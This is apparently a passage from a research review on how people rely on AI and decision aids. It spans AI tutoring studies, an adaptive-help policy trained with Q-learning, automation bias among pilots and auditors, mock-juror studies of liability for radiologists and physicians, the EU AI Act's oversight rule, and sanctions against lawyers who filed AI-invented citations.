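Two other studies found lasting benefits from tools that give answers freely. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) had undergraduates study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay, some with ordinary AI tools and some without. Those with AI did better on an unaided test immediately afterwards, and a smaller advantage remained a week later. The advantage lasted for students who used AI as a tutor but faded for those who had it write for them. The students with AI spent less time writing and more time reading and looking things up, which probably helped them on a test of their knowledge of the topic.

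*When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It* (Tsipursky, 2026) describes a study of 5,172 customer support agents whose software suggested replies during live conversations. They resolved 15% more issues per hour on average, with especially large gains among newer staff. When the software went down, agents who had been using it kept some of the improvement. This suggests that people can learn from an aid that recommends answers, although the outages were not a randomised test.

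Tsipursky's tentative explanation is feedback. An agent can adapt a suggested reply, see how one customer reacts and try again with the next. Few expert reviewers find out so quickly whether they were right.

### A policy that chooses the kind of help

If some people learn from answers and others from working things out, software could adapt its help to each person. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*. Online participants read about a fictional person, such as an obese cook who wants to become more flexible, and chose which of two sets of exercises would suit that person better. Before each question, a policy (a rule that assigns an action to every situation) determined what help to show.

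The policy's description of the situation, called the state, had five parts:

- whether the participant was high or low in "need for cognition", a measure of how much someone enjoys effortful thinking;
- which of four concepts the question tested, such as safety or the person's goal;
- whether the AI's suggestion was right;
- how well the participant had done on that concept so far;
- how well they had done on three unaided questions at the start.

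The concept had four possible values and each of the other four parts had two, making 4 × 2⁴ = 64 states. In each state, the policy could show nothing, an explanation alone ("pilates supports flexibility goals"), a recommendation with an explanation, or a button that revealed both.

The reward for an action was

*r* = (1 − *λ*)*p* + *λd*,

where *p* is 1 if the participant gets the current question right and *d* is 1 if they later get an unaided question on the same concept right. Otherwise, each is 0. With *λ* = 0, only immediate accuracy counts. With *λ* = 1, only later learning does.

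To find the best actions, the researchers first gave 142 people different kinds of help at random. They then used Q-learning, which estimates the long-term value *Q* of taking action *a* in state *s* and repeatedly corrects the estimate:

*Q*(*s*, *a*) ← *Q*(*s*, *a*) + *α*[*r* + *γ* max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) − *Q*(*s*, *a*)].

Here *s*′ is the next state, *α* sets the size of each correction, and *γ* sets how much future rewards count. Future rewards had no weight in the accuracy policy (*γ* = 0) and almost full weight in the learning policy (*γ* = 0.99). Each policy then used the action with the highest *Q* in every state.

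| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 316 | 964 |
| Questions with possible help | 21 | 15 |
| Unaided questions afterwards | 6 | 9 |
| Immediate accuracy | Accuracy policy beat showing a recommendation every time | Accuracy policy beat all three non-adaptive designs |
| Later unaided score | Learning policy beat accuracy policy only for people low in need for cognition | No significant differences overall |

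The accuracy policy worked largely by hiding the AI's help when the AI was wrong. It could do this because the researchers had given it data on which suggestions were wrong, but a real system has to estimate that from its own uncertainty. In the second experiment, people low in need for cognition scored 77% with this policy, while the AI alone scored 73%.

The learning policy beat the accuracy policy only for one group in one experiment, and it did not do significantly better in either experiment than showing everyone a recommendation and explanation every time. The experiments provide much stronger evidence that such systems could improve decisions than that they could improve skills, although Harvard SEAS, the university's engineering school, suggests in its account of the research that they could do both.

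The second experiment also directly tested withholding the answer, by showing some people only the explanations and others the same explanations with recommendations. Among people low in need for cognition, those who saw only explanations learned more (*p* = 0.04) but also over-relied more on the AI when it was wrong, although both differences were barely significant. When the AI was wrong, its explanation was a true but unhelpful fact in favour of the worse exercises, such as that running would push the person to their maximum intensity. People who reasoned from that fact could reach the wrong choice.

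Offering help on request didn't suit everyone either. When people had to click a button to get help, those high in need for cognition did so 52% of the time and the others only 21%.

Buçinca and colleagues suggest that people had too little practice in the second experiment, and that the explanations taught facts about exercise when the task required trade-offs. Adapting the practice may work better than adapting the help. The Mack Institute's *Research Spotlight* describes a five-month Python course at ten high schools in Taipei, where all the students had an AI tutor but only some had problems matched to their level. The students with matched problems scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on the exam.

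### A Socratic tutor for medical students

Medical students are much closer to expert reviewers than any of these groups. *Beyond Socratic Questioning* describes an AI tutor for students practising on simulated patients. In one transcript, the patient is breathless, swollen and passing little urine. The student ranks a kidney disease first, cirrhosis of the liver second and heart failure third. The tutor asks several questions about the first choice, then asks whether a disease elsewhere in the body might explain the symptoms better. The student replies, "Heart or liver?" The tutor praises this and asks whether the symptoms "could possibly point to a cardiac function issue", and the student agrees that heart failure would fit.

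The student had considered heart failure from the start, but the tutor's question settled whether the problem was in the heart or the liver. The student may have learned to weigh the two more carefully, or to follow the tutor's hints. The researchers interviewed students about using the tutor, but people can judge their own learning badly, as the Turkish pupils did. Giving the student a similar patient a month later, without the tutor, would be a much better test.

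### Reflection that depends on prompts

Even if questions improve people's decisions, they may not make people better at questioning themselves. De Jong (2026), in *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement*, asks whether reflective prompts could themselves cause deskilling. A doctor who gets a question about every case may come to wait for it, much as an endoscopist may wait for the software to draw a box. With repetition, the doctor may also start answering without thinking, as people do with computer warnings. If the hospital then removed the tool, the doctor would not be in the habit of reflecting without prompts.

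The opposite is also plausible. Senior doctors question trainees to teach them to ask themselves the same questions, and questions from software might have the same effect. Most of the studies de Jong reviews lasted a single session, so they can't show which effect occurs.

A proper test would follow working professionals for months and then remove the prompts. Suppose radiologists open a patient's earlier scan in 60% of cases without being asked, and in 90% when software prompts them. After six months the prompts stop:

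| Rate after the prompts stop | Rate among radiologists never prompted | Likely conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 60% | The prompts built a habit |
| 60% | 60% | The prompts worked only while they were there |
| 45% | 60% | The prompts replaced a habit |

The software should silently record whether radiologists checked, because asking them would be another prompt. The trial would also need old scans with known answers, since radiologists can open a scan without reading it well. Another group could get prompts that gradually become less frequent, which might keep the benefit without the dependence. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), a trial in UK classrooms, likewise recommends giving each student one kind of support throughout a study, ideally for several months, and testing them independently.

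The trial should also include a group that gets recommendations, because a hospital may be choosing between AI that asks questions and AI that gives recommendations. Questions could weaken the habit of reflecting, but less than recommendations would.

### From pupils and online workers to experts

These results probably apply best to trainees and to experts learning something new. More than half of the programmers in the Trio experiment had been coding for at least seven years, although Anthropic calls them mostly junior in its summary of the study. Those without AI scored higher on average at every level of experience. Experience in a field evidently doesn't guarantee that people will learn a new part of it while AI does the work.

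The experiments provide much less evidence about skills that experts already have. A radiologist with 20 years of practice needs to maintain a method rather than develop one, as a pupil must when learning to solve a new kind of problem. Experts may also respond differently to the form of help. In the Harvard experiments, people high in need for cognition learned about the same amount under every policy, and many doctors and auditors probably resemble them.

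Results from online workers need extra caution. In an early pilot of the Trio experiment, 35% of the people assigned to work without AI used it anyway, and about 25% still did after stricter warnings. Shen and Tamkin then moved to another recruitment service and checked screen recordings. In a study without such checks, some of the "unaided" scores may come from people who used AI.

Mistakes also matter more at work. A pupil who gets a practice problem wrong because the tutor withheld the answer loses a few minutes, but a wrong diagnosis could seriously harm a patient. Hospitals can largely avoid this risk by having trainees attempt archived scans before seeing the answers, and by using whichever aid makes diagnosis most accurate for current patients.

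## Why professional stakes lead experts to follow or reject advice

An auditor who accepts a wrong answer from a machine may have to defend it to a regulator or a court. That ought to make auditors check more carefully, and in some experiments people who must answer for their work make fewer errors. In others, they seem to choose whatever will be easiest to defend. They may follow advice they don't believe or reject advice that is right, depending on who will judge them.

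### Being answerable for accuracy

Much of the early work on accountability and automation used simulated flights. In one experiment, which Skitka describes in *Automation*, a report for NASA, 80 students followed a moving target with a joystick while watching gauges and a map. Half also had an aid that announced events and gave instructions for responding. The researchers warned these students that the aid could be wrong but said the gauges were always right.

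The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students who had it missed an average of 2.44 of those six, compared with 0.18 for students without an aid. It also gave six wrong instructions, and students followed an average of 3.92 of them even though the correct reading was on the same screen. (They still responded correctly more often overall than students without the aid, because it was usually right.)

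In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that participants who had to answer for their accuracy or their overall performance made fewer such errors. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* describes a similar result with 52 students who identified targets in a simulated battle. Students whose aid was right 60% of the time made more errors than those whose aid was right 80% of the time, but accountability removed the difference.

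*Automation bias*, by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, tested airline pilots in flight scenarios where the automation sometimes failed. Instructions that made the pilots accountable had no significant effect, perhaps because pilots are already responsible for their passengers' lives. Reminding radiologists that they are responsible for the reports they sign may have just as little effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance and their use of the automation did check it more often and make fewer errors. But the researchers found this pattern only after the experiment, and careful pilots may simply be more likely to describe themselves as accountable.

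### Answering for a result or for a method

People can be accountable for the outcome of a decision, meaning whether it turned out to be right, or for the process, meaning how they reached it. A hospital, for example, could judge a radiologist by the number of cancers missed, or by whether they compared each scan with earlier ones and recorded a reason for disagreeing with the software.

In the flight simulator, the two kinds of accountability required almost the same behaviour. A glance at the gauge gave the right answer, so anyone who wanted a good result had reason to check it. Auditors have no such gauge. Suppose there is serious fraud at one client in 100. An auditor who never looks for fraud will be right about the other 99, while a careful one may still miss the fraud if managers have hidden it well. An employer that looked only at results would take years to tell the two auditors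 apart.

Outcome accountability works better when results come often and soon, as they do for weather forecasters. Process accountability suits slower and rarer outcomes, but people can document the required process without using it to decide. *An examination of the factors that influence an auditor's decision* (Hayes, 2006) describes an experiment by Kachelmeier and Messier in which auditors had to use a formula to decide how many items of stock to examine. They chose a number themselves and then "worked backwards" to inputs that would produce it, so an inspector who read the file would have seen a correctly completed formula.

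### An answer to point to in court

According to Jennings, Kneer and Reckers (1993), in *The Significance of Audit Decision Aids and Precase Jurists' Attitudes*, some accounting firms adopted decision aids so that auditors would follow a standard the firm believed it could defend in a lawsuit. But plaintiffs can also use that standard against an auditor who departs from it. In an experiment by Lowe et al., jurors held auditors less responsible for a failed audit when the auditors had followed a highly reliable aid that turned out to be wrong, and more responsible when they had overridden it.

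This changes the best choice for an auditor who wants to avoid blame. Suppose the auditor and the aid disagree on a yes-or-no question, and the auditor thinks the aid has a probability *p* of being right. Let *F* be the personal cost of being wrong after following the aid, and *D* the cost of being wrong after departing from it. The expected cost is (1 − *p*)*F* for following and *pD* for departing, so following is safer when

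*p* > *F*/(*F* + *D*).

| Personal cost of each mistake | Following is safer if the aid's chance of being right is above |
|---|---|
| Both mistakes cost the same | 50% |
| Wrongly departing costs three times as much | 25% |
| Wrongly following costs three times as much | 75% |

An auditor in the second row would do better to follow advice that is probably wrong. In the third row, the auditor would do better to reject advice that has a 70% chance of being right, perhaps because colleagues look down on anyone who defers to a computer.

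An experiment with 118 audit practitioners seemed to show the pattern in the second row. In *The effects of control risk and litigation risk on decision aid reliance*, Gomaa, Hunton and Rose (2008) varied the risk of a lawsuit and the risk that the client's controls would fail to stop an error. Auditors relied more on the aid when either risk was high. When both were high, they relied on it even more, and their confidence in their own judgments fell. *Auditors & Decision Aids*, a longer summary of the experiment, adds that the aid's recommendation was deliberately unrealistic. The auditors who relied most heavily on the aid believed it would help them defend their decisions in court.

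These results deserve very little weight, because one of the three researchers was James Hunton. A university investigation concluded that he had fabricated data in two other papers and that all of his research at the university "must now be considered suspect". Retraction Watch, a site that tracks withdrawn research, has counted 37 retractions of his work. One was another study of reliance on decision aids, among financial analysts, according to the site's *Former accounting prof adds his 33rd retraction*. The publisher's listing for the 2008 paper shows no retraction, but that doesn't make its data reliable.

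*The Effect of Time Pressure, Task Complexity and Litigation Risk* reports a similar result from another experiment, in which each of the three pressures in its title increased auditors' reliance on an aid. The manuscript is anonymous, so it may not be independent of the 2008 study. Greater reliance also may not be defensive, since using an aid more on a risky client is sensible if the aid is more accurate than the auditor. The unrealistic recommendation in the 2008 experiment would have helped to distinguish prudence from self-protection if that experiment's data were not in doubt.

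It is therefore plausible that auditors follow aids to protect themselves, and the jurors' reactions give them a reason to. But the direct evidence that they do so against their own judgment is weak.

### Two ways of rejecting an aid

Researchers have more often worried that auditors use decision aids too little. In *The Effects of Decision Consequences on Auditors' Reliance on Decision Aids in Audit Planning* (1997), Boatsman, Moeckel and Pei recorded auditors' planning judgments before and after they saw an aid's prediction about management fraud. Auditors who did not rely on the aid either ignored its prediction and kept their original plan, or moved the plan away from what the prediction supported.

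An auditor who keeps the original plan may not have read the aid's prediction, or may have read it and seen nothing new. An auditor who moves away from the prediction has reacted to it, perhaps because they think they know when the aid fails. The difference matters to a firm that wants to fix the problem, because showing the prediction more prominently might help with the first auditor and do nothing for the second. If the firm recorded only final decisions, both auditors would appear to have disagreed with the aid.

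The experiment also attached penalties to bad decisions. Hayes reports that auditors tended to ignore the aid when the penalties applied, but the manuscript on litigation risk cites the same experiment as evidence that auditors rely on aids more when failure is costly. The experiment is therefore safer evidence of how auditors reject advice than of what penalties do.

Confidence is one common reason for rejecting advice. In research that Hayes reviews, people who were surer of their own judgment relied less on aids, even when the aids would have helped. Having to justify a decision can also reduce reliance, as Ashton (1990) found when people rated bonds with help from a statistical model. A person who has to explain a rating in their own words can't easily do so by repeating the model's output. This finding is compatible with the idea that auditors use aids as a defence, because an auditor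 who expects a court to treat the firm's aid as a standard can justify a decision by saying that they followed it.

In both situations, people may be anticipating what their audience will accept. In *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla note that accountability often leads people to work harder and make better decisions, but that guessing what a third party prefers can make decisions worse.

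Hayes's own experiment suggests a less defensive explanation, that some auditors may ignore a score because they don't see what it adds. Among 132 senior-level auditors assessing fraud risk, reliance on an aid depended more on whether they thought it was useful than on how confident they were. This fits Eining et al.'s finding that auditors did better with a system that involved them in a dialogue.

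### When the AI contradicts the client

*Man Versus Machine* (Commerford, Dennis and colleagues, 2022) provides the strongest evidence that auditors discount AI. In the experiment, 170 audit seniors examined a bank's allowance for loan losses, the amount it sets aside for loans that customers may not repay. An allowance that is too small overstates the bank's profit. Every auditor received the same evidence from their firm that the allowance was too small. Some were told that the evidence came from the firm's human specialists and others that it came from the firm's AI system, with the same description of its accuracy.

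Auditors proposed smaller corrections when the evidence came from the AI, particularly when the bank's managers had used relatively objective inputs. *Complex Estimates and Auditor Reliance on Artificial Intelligence*, an earlier version of the paper, explains this as a matter of relative weight. If *M* is the managers' figure, *S* the specialist's, and *w* the weight that the auditor gives the specialist, then

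proposed correction = *w*(*S* − *M*).

Suppose the managers set aside $10 million and the specialist estimates that $14 million is needed. An auditor who gives the specialist's estimate a weight of 0.75 proposes a correction of $3 million. With a weight of 0.5, the correction is $2 million, and the bank reports $1 million more profit before tax.

Rejecting the machine's advice therefore led these auditors to trust the client more. This kind of under-reliance is especially bad because the client has a stake in the answer. The managers' neater method did not guarantee fairness either, since they had chosen its market data. According to the earlier version, the source of the firm's evidence made no such difference when the managers' figure openly depended on loan officers' judgment.

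The experiment can't show how much weight the evidence deserved, so auditors may have given the AI too little weight or the human specialists too much. The auditors also faced no real lawsuit, and they might behave differently if a partner asked them to explain a $4 million disagreement. Still, both groups saw the same evidence, so its quality can't explain the difference between them.

Auditors rely on some algorithms more than others. In *Reliance on Algorithmic Estimates*, Commerford and Ulla (2025) asked experienced auditors to evaluate a patent. When the patent's value was harder to estimate, the auditors became more willing to rely on an algorithm that learned from new data than on one that stayed fixed. Distrust of opaque systems can't explain this result, because a learning system is usually harder to inspect.

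### A threat to the auditor's own skill

Some of the resistance may have more to do with how auditors see themselves. In *What's Really Behind AI Aversion in Auditing?*, Peecher, Pietsch and colleagues (2026) describe two experiments they published in Contemporary Accounting Research. They argue that firms' enthusiasm for digital skills makes experienced auditors feel inadequate, and that some cope by finding fault with AI-based advice.

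The auditors first ranked their professional skills. Most put analytical thinking and problem-solving near the top, and data analytics and IT near the bottom. Some then wrote about their strongest skills and others about their weakest. Next, they all assessed a discount rate that a client's managers had used to value an asset. A discount rate converts future income into a present value, and a small change in the rate can change that value a lot. For example, an income of $1 million a year forever is worth $10 million at 10%, but $12.5 million at 8%.

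The managers' rate was aggressive, and a specialist told every auditor so. The researchers varied only how much the specialist had relied on AI. Auditors who had written about their weakest skills gave less weight to advice that relied heavily on AI, and they thought the specialist less competent. Auditors who had written about their strongest skills did not give such advice less weight.

The second experiment added a neutral group that wrote about their commute, according to Gies Business, the University of Illinois business school. Auditors who had written about their strengths gave the AI-based advice more weight than this group did. Without this comparison, making one group feel worse could have explained the entire first result.

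This is good evidence that a threat to people's sense of competence can affect how they treat advice, but it doesn't show that most resistance to AI is defensive. Peecher and colleagues cite a survey in which 88% of auditors thought AI tools risked undermining professional judgment, and the experiments on anchoring partly support their concern.

The specialist's advice was also always good. An exercise that makes auditors more receptive will help when the specialist is right, but could do harm when the specialist is wrong. Repeating the experiment with some flawed advice would show whether auditors who wrote about their strengths became better judges of advice or just more willing to accept it.

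### Whether automation weakens the motive to check

Accountability has limited effect if the work no longer engages people. In *How Does Generative AI Automation Affect Auditors’ Motivation and Judgment Quality?*, Holmstrom and Peters predict that auditors who let AI do one task will be less motivated and show worse judgment on the next. They base this on self-determination theory, which holds that motivation depends on feeling in control, competent and connected to other people. Their study is a registered report, in which researchers submit their predictions and methods for review before they collect data. They have not yet published results.

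In the first planned experiment, auditors either work through a bank's loan losses themselves or watch a ChatGPT-style system do most of the work, then answer questions about their motivation. In the second, auditors do the same kind of task, then review a different client without AI. That client's file contains some obvious problems and others that auditors can find only by connecting several pieces of information. Before opening the file, half of the auditors rank reasons for finding their work rewarding. The experiment tests whether this ranking offsets any harm from using AI.

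Holmstrom and Peters plan to recruit 120 auditors for each experiment. The second experiment divides them into four groups of 30. A comparison between two groups of that size has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is large, at about 0.7 standard deviations or more. If they find no effect, a moderate one could still exist.

The closest published evidence comes from the general public. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran four online experiments with 3,562 people for *Human-generative AI collaboration enhances task performance but undermines human’s intrinsic motivation*. Working with AI improved performance, but people felt less motivated and more bored when they moved on to a task without it, according to a summary published by the American Association for Physician Leadership. Boredom in an online experiment is weak evidence that auditors would miss fraud. But if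 auditors react similarly, a firm could lose some of the personal sense of accountability that, among the pilots, went with careful checking.

### When a question leaves the expert exposed

All the advice in these experiments came as an answer or an instruction, so any conclusion about question-style aids is an inference. Fear of being second-guessed probably makes a recommendation more attractive. If an auditor follows a "low risk" score and a fraud later surfaces, the auditor can shift some of the blame to the firm's approved software, but a question-style aid provides no answer to blame.

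The file may even make things worse. Suppose the aid prompts the auditor to explain why a contract is missing, and the auditor types that the client misfiled it. If the contract turns out never to have existed, the record shows that the auditor dismissed a warning. An auditor who foresees this may order extra tests in response to every question, however trivial, or write answers that reveal as little as possible, instead of reflecting on the questions as the designers wanted.

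Questions from an AI are safer for the expert than a score when whoever reviews the file cares about method. The US fraud standard calls for auditors to have a questioning mind, and a specific answer backed by evidence shows this better than accepting a score does. For the missing contract, the auditor could record a call to the supplier and a copy that the supplier sent directly. The firm would have to reward this work even when it finds nothing, which is the usual result.

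Questions from an AI may suit auditors who feel that it threatens their skill, because answering draws on the analytical ability they value in themselves. A recommendation can seem more like a replacement for that ability. Some experienced auditors, however, might resent having a machine quiz them.

In the bank's loan-loss case, asking "Who chose the market data?" might lead an auditor to notice that the managers' tidy calculation depends on selected inputs. The auditor would still need the AI's estimate to learn that the allowance is $4 million too small.

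A firm can also change the stakes without changing the aid. If it treats a well-documented override no more harshly than a well-documented agreement, *D* falls to the level of *F*, and the threshold for following the aid returns to 50%. For auditors to believe this, managers would have to review some of the cases in which auditors followed the aid, as well as those in which they overrode it. Otherwise, agreeing with the aid would still be the easiest way to avoid being questioned.

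## Who answers for a decision made with AI

An auditor who follows an aid for fear of a lawsuit is predicting how other people will assign blame. Researchers can test some of these predictions by asking mock jurors to judge doctors who accepted or rejected AI advice. The jurors have usually judged doctors less harshly for agreeing with the AI. Courts and regulators mostly hold the person who signs responsible, often with little evidence that this person can catch the AI's mistakes.

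### One missed cancer

Suppose a hospital replaces its mammography scanners, and nobody resets the threshold at which its AI system flags a scan. The vendor knew that new scanners could distort the scores and mentioned this deep in the manual. Three months later, the system gives a woman's scan a low score. A radiologist with 50 scans to read that hour looks at it for about a minute, sees nothing and signs "Negative". A year later, a doctor finds a tumour that was faintly visible on the earlier scan.

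| Responsibility | Radiologist | Hospital | Vendor |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Causal:** could they have prevented the delay? | Probably, with a longer look | Probably, with the right threshold | Possibly, with a clearer warning |
| **Moral:** do they deserve blame, given what they knew and controlled? | Some, though managers set the pace | A good deal, for the pace and the threshold | Some, for hiding a known risk in the manual |
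| **Professional:** did they meet the standards of their role? | Doubtful, after such a brief look | Its managers did not test the system after a major change | Its engineers may have no comparable code |
| **Legal:** might they owe compensation or face a penalty? | Yes, if a reasonable colleague would have seen the tumour | Yes, for its own failings or its employee's | Perhaps, for a defective product or a poor warning |

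Any one of the three might have prevented the delay without the others, so causal responsibility does not divide into shares that add up to 100%. Compensation has to be divided into such shares, which can make responsibility look more clearly divided in law than it is in fact.

A small change in the facts of the case shifts the blame. If the threshold was right and the radiologist never opened an earlier scan that would have revealed the tumour, most of the blame falls on the radiologist. If only someone who already knew where to look could have seen the tumour, the radiologist may have contributed to the delay without being at fault.

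Fischer and colleagues say that professional responsibility includes a duty to gather and weigh the relevant information and to know the reasons for a decision. They add that knowing the reasons lets a person account for a past decision and make better ones in future. A hospital that asks only who missed the tumour addresses only the past decision, and may leave the threshold unchanged.

Doctors are unsure how the law would divide responsibility. In *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence*, an interview study in psychiatry, they disagreed about whether they, their institution or the developer would be liable for a flawed recommendation. One psychiatrist thought that if a doctor trusted the machine and the patient died, the doctor would still be at fault.

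### The nearest human

A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argued that the human operator of a highly automated system can take the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent. According to EPIC, a network of ethnographers who work with industry, this protects the technology by shifting blame to the nearest operator. It can happen by accident or by design.

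Elish studied well-known accidents and their press coverage, including the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 and the loss of an Air France airliner in 2009. The missed cancer could easily follow the same pattern, because the radiologist's name is on the report, while the patient's lawyer may never hear about the threshold, which is a number in a settings menu. Famous accidents can show that the pattern exists, but not how often it occurs. Operators also sometimes make inexcusable mistakes.

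The usual reply is that a named signatory has a reason to check. If a report came from "the screening service", each person involved could assume that someone else had checked it properly. Experiments give this some support, since people who had to answer for their accuracy made fewer errors, although telling airline pilots they were accountable made no difference.

Making people sign for a decision can motivate them to do only what their circumstances allow. Suppose radiologists find 30% of the tumours that the AI has missed if they spend one minute on each scan, and 50% if they spend two. If the schedule allows one minute, fear of a lawsuit may usefully keep the rate from falling below 30%, but only the hospital can provide the second minute needed to reach 50%.

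This makes the reply a good argument for holding hospitals liable too. *How Much Can Potential Jurors Tell Us About Liability* (2021), a commentary on juror experiments, points out that liability is likely to influence the hospitals that adopt AI tools and the developers who build them, as well as the doctors who use them.

### How jurors judge a doctor who disagrees

Legal scholars used to worry that malpractice law would discourage doctors from following unusual AI advice, because courts favour standard care. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) tested this with a story about a woman with ovarian cancer. A hospital's AI system recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or five times that dose. The physician accepted or rejected the advice, and the treatment harmed the patient. Each participant read one version and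 rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made that decision.

*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with Americans in 2023 and extended it to Germany. It also surveyed German physicians, because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts.

| | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German physicians |
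|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AI advised standard dose, physician accepted** | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| **AI advised standard dose, physician rejected it** | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| **AI advised high dose, physician accepted** | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| **AI advised high dose, physician rejected it** | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| **Average gain from agreeing with the AI** | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
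| **Average gain from giving the standard dose** | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

The largest gap, 5.77 against 3.87, combines two effects, because a physician who rejected advice to give the standard dose gave the high one. We can separate the effects by comparing physicians who gave the same dose. In the 2020 sample, agreeing with the AI was worth

5.77 − 4.55 = 1.22 points for those who gave the standard dose, and

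5.09 − 3.87 = 1.22 points for those who gave the high dose.

In that sample, agreeing with the AI therefore mattered more than following standard care, the opposite of what the scholars had feared. But the study's design may exaggerate the value of agreement. The treatment always harmed the patient, so physicians who rejected the AI's advice had, in hindsight, rejected good advice.

Tobia and colleagues predicted that the incentive to agree with medical AI would grow as it became more common. But a later study found that, among Americans, the incentive had shrunk by two-thirds by 2023. That study used a different survey panel and worded the question differently, so attitudes may have changed less than this drop suggests.

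The German physicians were more lenient overall, and their ratings did not clearly depend on whether their fictional colleague had given the standard dose. Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that the physicians considered both the AI's advice and standard care. But a simpler rule, judging the colleague only by whether he or she followed the AI, fits the ratings about as well, and a sample of 248 physicians is too small to distinguish between the two explanations.

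None of these participants heard rival experts or discussed the case with other jurors. Neither study included a version without AI, so they cannot show whether consulting an AI lowers a doctor's risk of liability.

### What the machine saw and the radiologist missed

Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment by Bernstein and colleagues in which more than 1,300 people judged a hypothetical malpractice case. They considered the radiologist more culpable for missing an abnormality if an AI system had detected it. Bernstein warned that this could leave radiologists worse off than if they had missed it without using AI.

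According to Medicine@Brown (2025), half of the participants sided with the patient when both the AI and the radiologist had missed a brain bleed. The proportion fell to a third when participants learned the system's false omission rate, the share of its negative results that are wrong. In the earlier screening example, 5 of the 5,975 unmarked scans showed cancer, a false omission rate of under 0.1%. A juror who hears such a low rate can understand why the radiologist didn't expect to find anything.

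Expecting an AI system to be right also makes reviewers complacent. If the system's low error rate excuses a radiologist who misses a finding, then a very reliable system gives radiologists a legal defense for checking its negative results less carefully.

The order of work also matters. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports a study of 282 mock jurors, published in March 2026. In the case they considered, a radiologist saw no bleed on a brain scan that an AI system had correctly flagged as abnormal. The patient then received a clot-dissolving drug, which made the bleeding worse, according to AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026).

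Nearly 75% of the jurors found a breach of the duty of care when the radiologist had read the scan only once, after seeing the flag, compared with 53% when the radiologist had also read it before seeing the flag. With about 140 people in each group, the margin of error on that difference is roughly 11 points. The extra reading changed nothing for the patient, so jurors were evidently giving the radiologist credit for the method.

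### When disagreement becomes the risky choice

These verdicts put radiologists in a difficult position when they think the AI is wrong. "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you," says Grayson Baird, one of the researchers. He expects the resulting caution to cause patients unnecessary tests and anxiety.

The size of the effect depends on what a false alarm costs. Let *q* be the probability that the patient has a bleed, *v* the chance that a juror would side with the patient after a miss, *L* the cost to the radiologist of losing a lawsuit, and *c* the personal cost of calling a healthy scan abnormal. Calling the scan abnormal protects the radiologist when

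*qvL* > (1 − *q*)*c*, or *q* > *c*/(*c* + *vL*).

If we assume that a false alarm costs the radiologist 5% as much as a lost lawsuit, the two brain-bleed experiments give these thresholds:

| Circumstances of the miss | Jurors siding with the patient | Safer to call the scan abnormal if the chance of a bleed is above |
|---|---|---|
| AI flagged it, one reading | 75% | 6% |
| AI flagged it, two readings | 53% | 9% |
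| AI missed it too | 50% | 9% |
| AI missed it too, jurors told its false omission rate | 33% | 13% |

On these assumptions, a self-protective radiologist already had good reason to call doubtful scans abnormal. Contradicting an AI flag strengthens that reason, though by less than Baird's remark might suggest. (The calculation treats jurors' individual views as if they were verdicts and assumes that every miss is equally likely to lead to a lawsuit.)

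Some caution makes medical sense before giving a drug that could worsen a bleed. The dilemma is harder when the AI warns about something the clinician can assess better in person. The psychiatric physicians described a tool that flags a patient as a suicide risk when a conversation with the patient suggests otherwise. A doctor who trusts the conversation may be right, but still has to consider how ignoring the flag would look in court.

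Hospitals can ease the pressure by having radiologists record a first reading, though this adds time to every scan. Defence lawyers can also tell jurors how often the AI is wrong, but this helps only after a lawsuit has begun.

### The EU's rule on automation bias

*Article 14* of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on a system's output.

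None of these duties applies yet. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them:

| High-risk system | Article 14 applies from |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment | 2 December 2027 |
| Products covered by Annex I, including many medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

The later date probably applies to most AI that reads scans. Systems already on the market when the rules begin to apply are exempt unless their design changes significantly. However, providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private clinic could therefore buy a mammography system today and use it for years without Article 14 ever applying to it.

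The clause on automation bias calls for awareness but doesn't specify any check. The Act is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from biometric data. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some policing and border work. A similar rule for mammograms would require two radiologists to verify each AI finding, which would use up much of the time AI screening saves.

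### Lawyers who file invented citations

Courts already penalise lawyers for failing to check AI output. In the best-known case, *Mata v. Avianca*, a federal judge in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers in 2023 for a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had made up. Hicks (2026) notes in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that most decisions since then have involved people representing themselves.

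The researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of such decisions. It held 2,334 cases from around the world on 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). A separate British tracker reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in October (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*).

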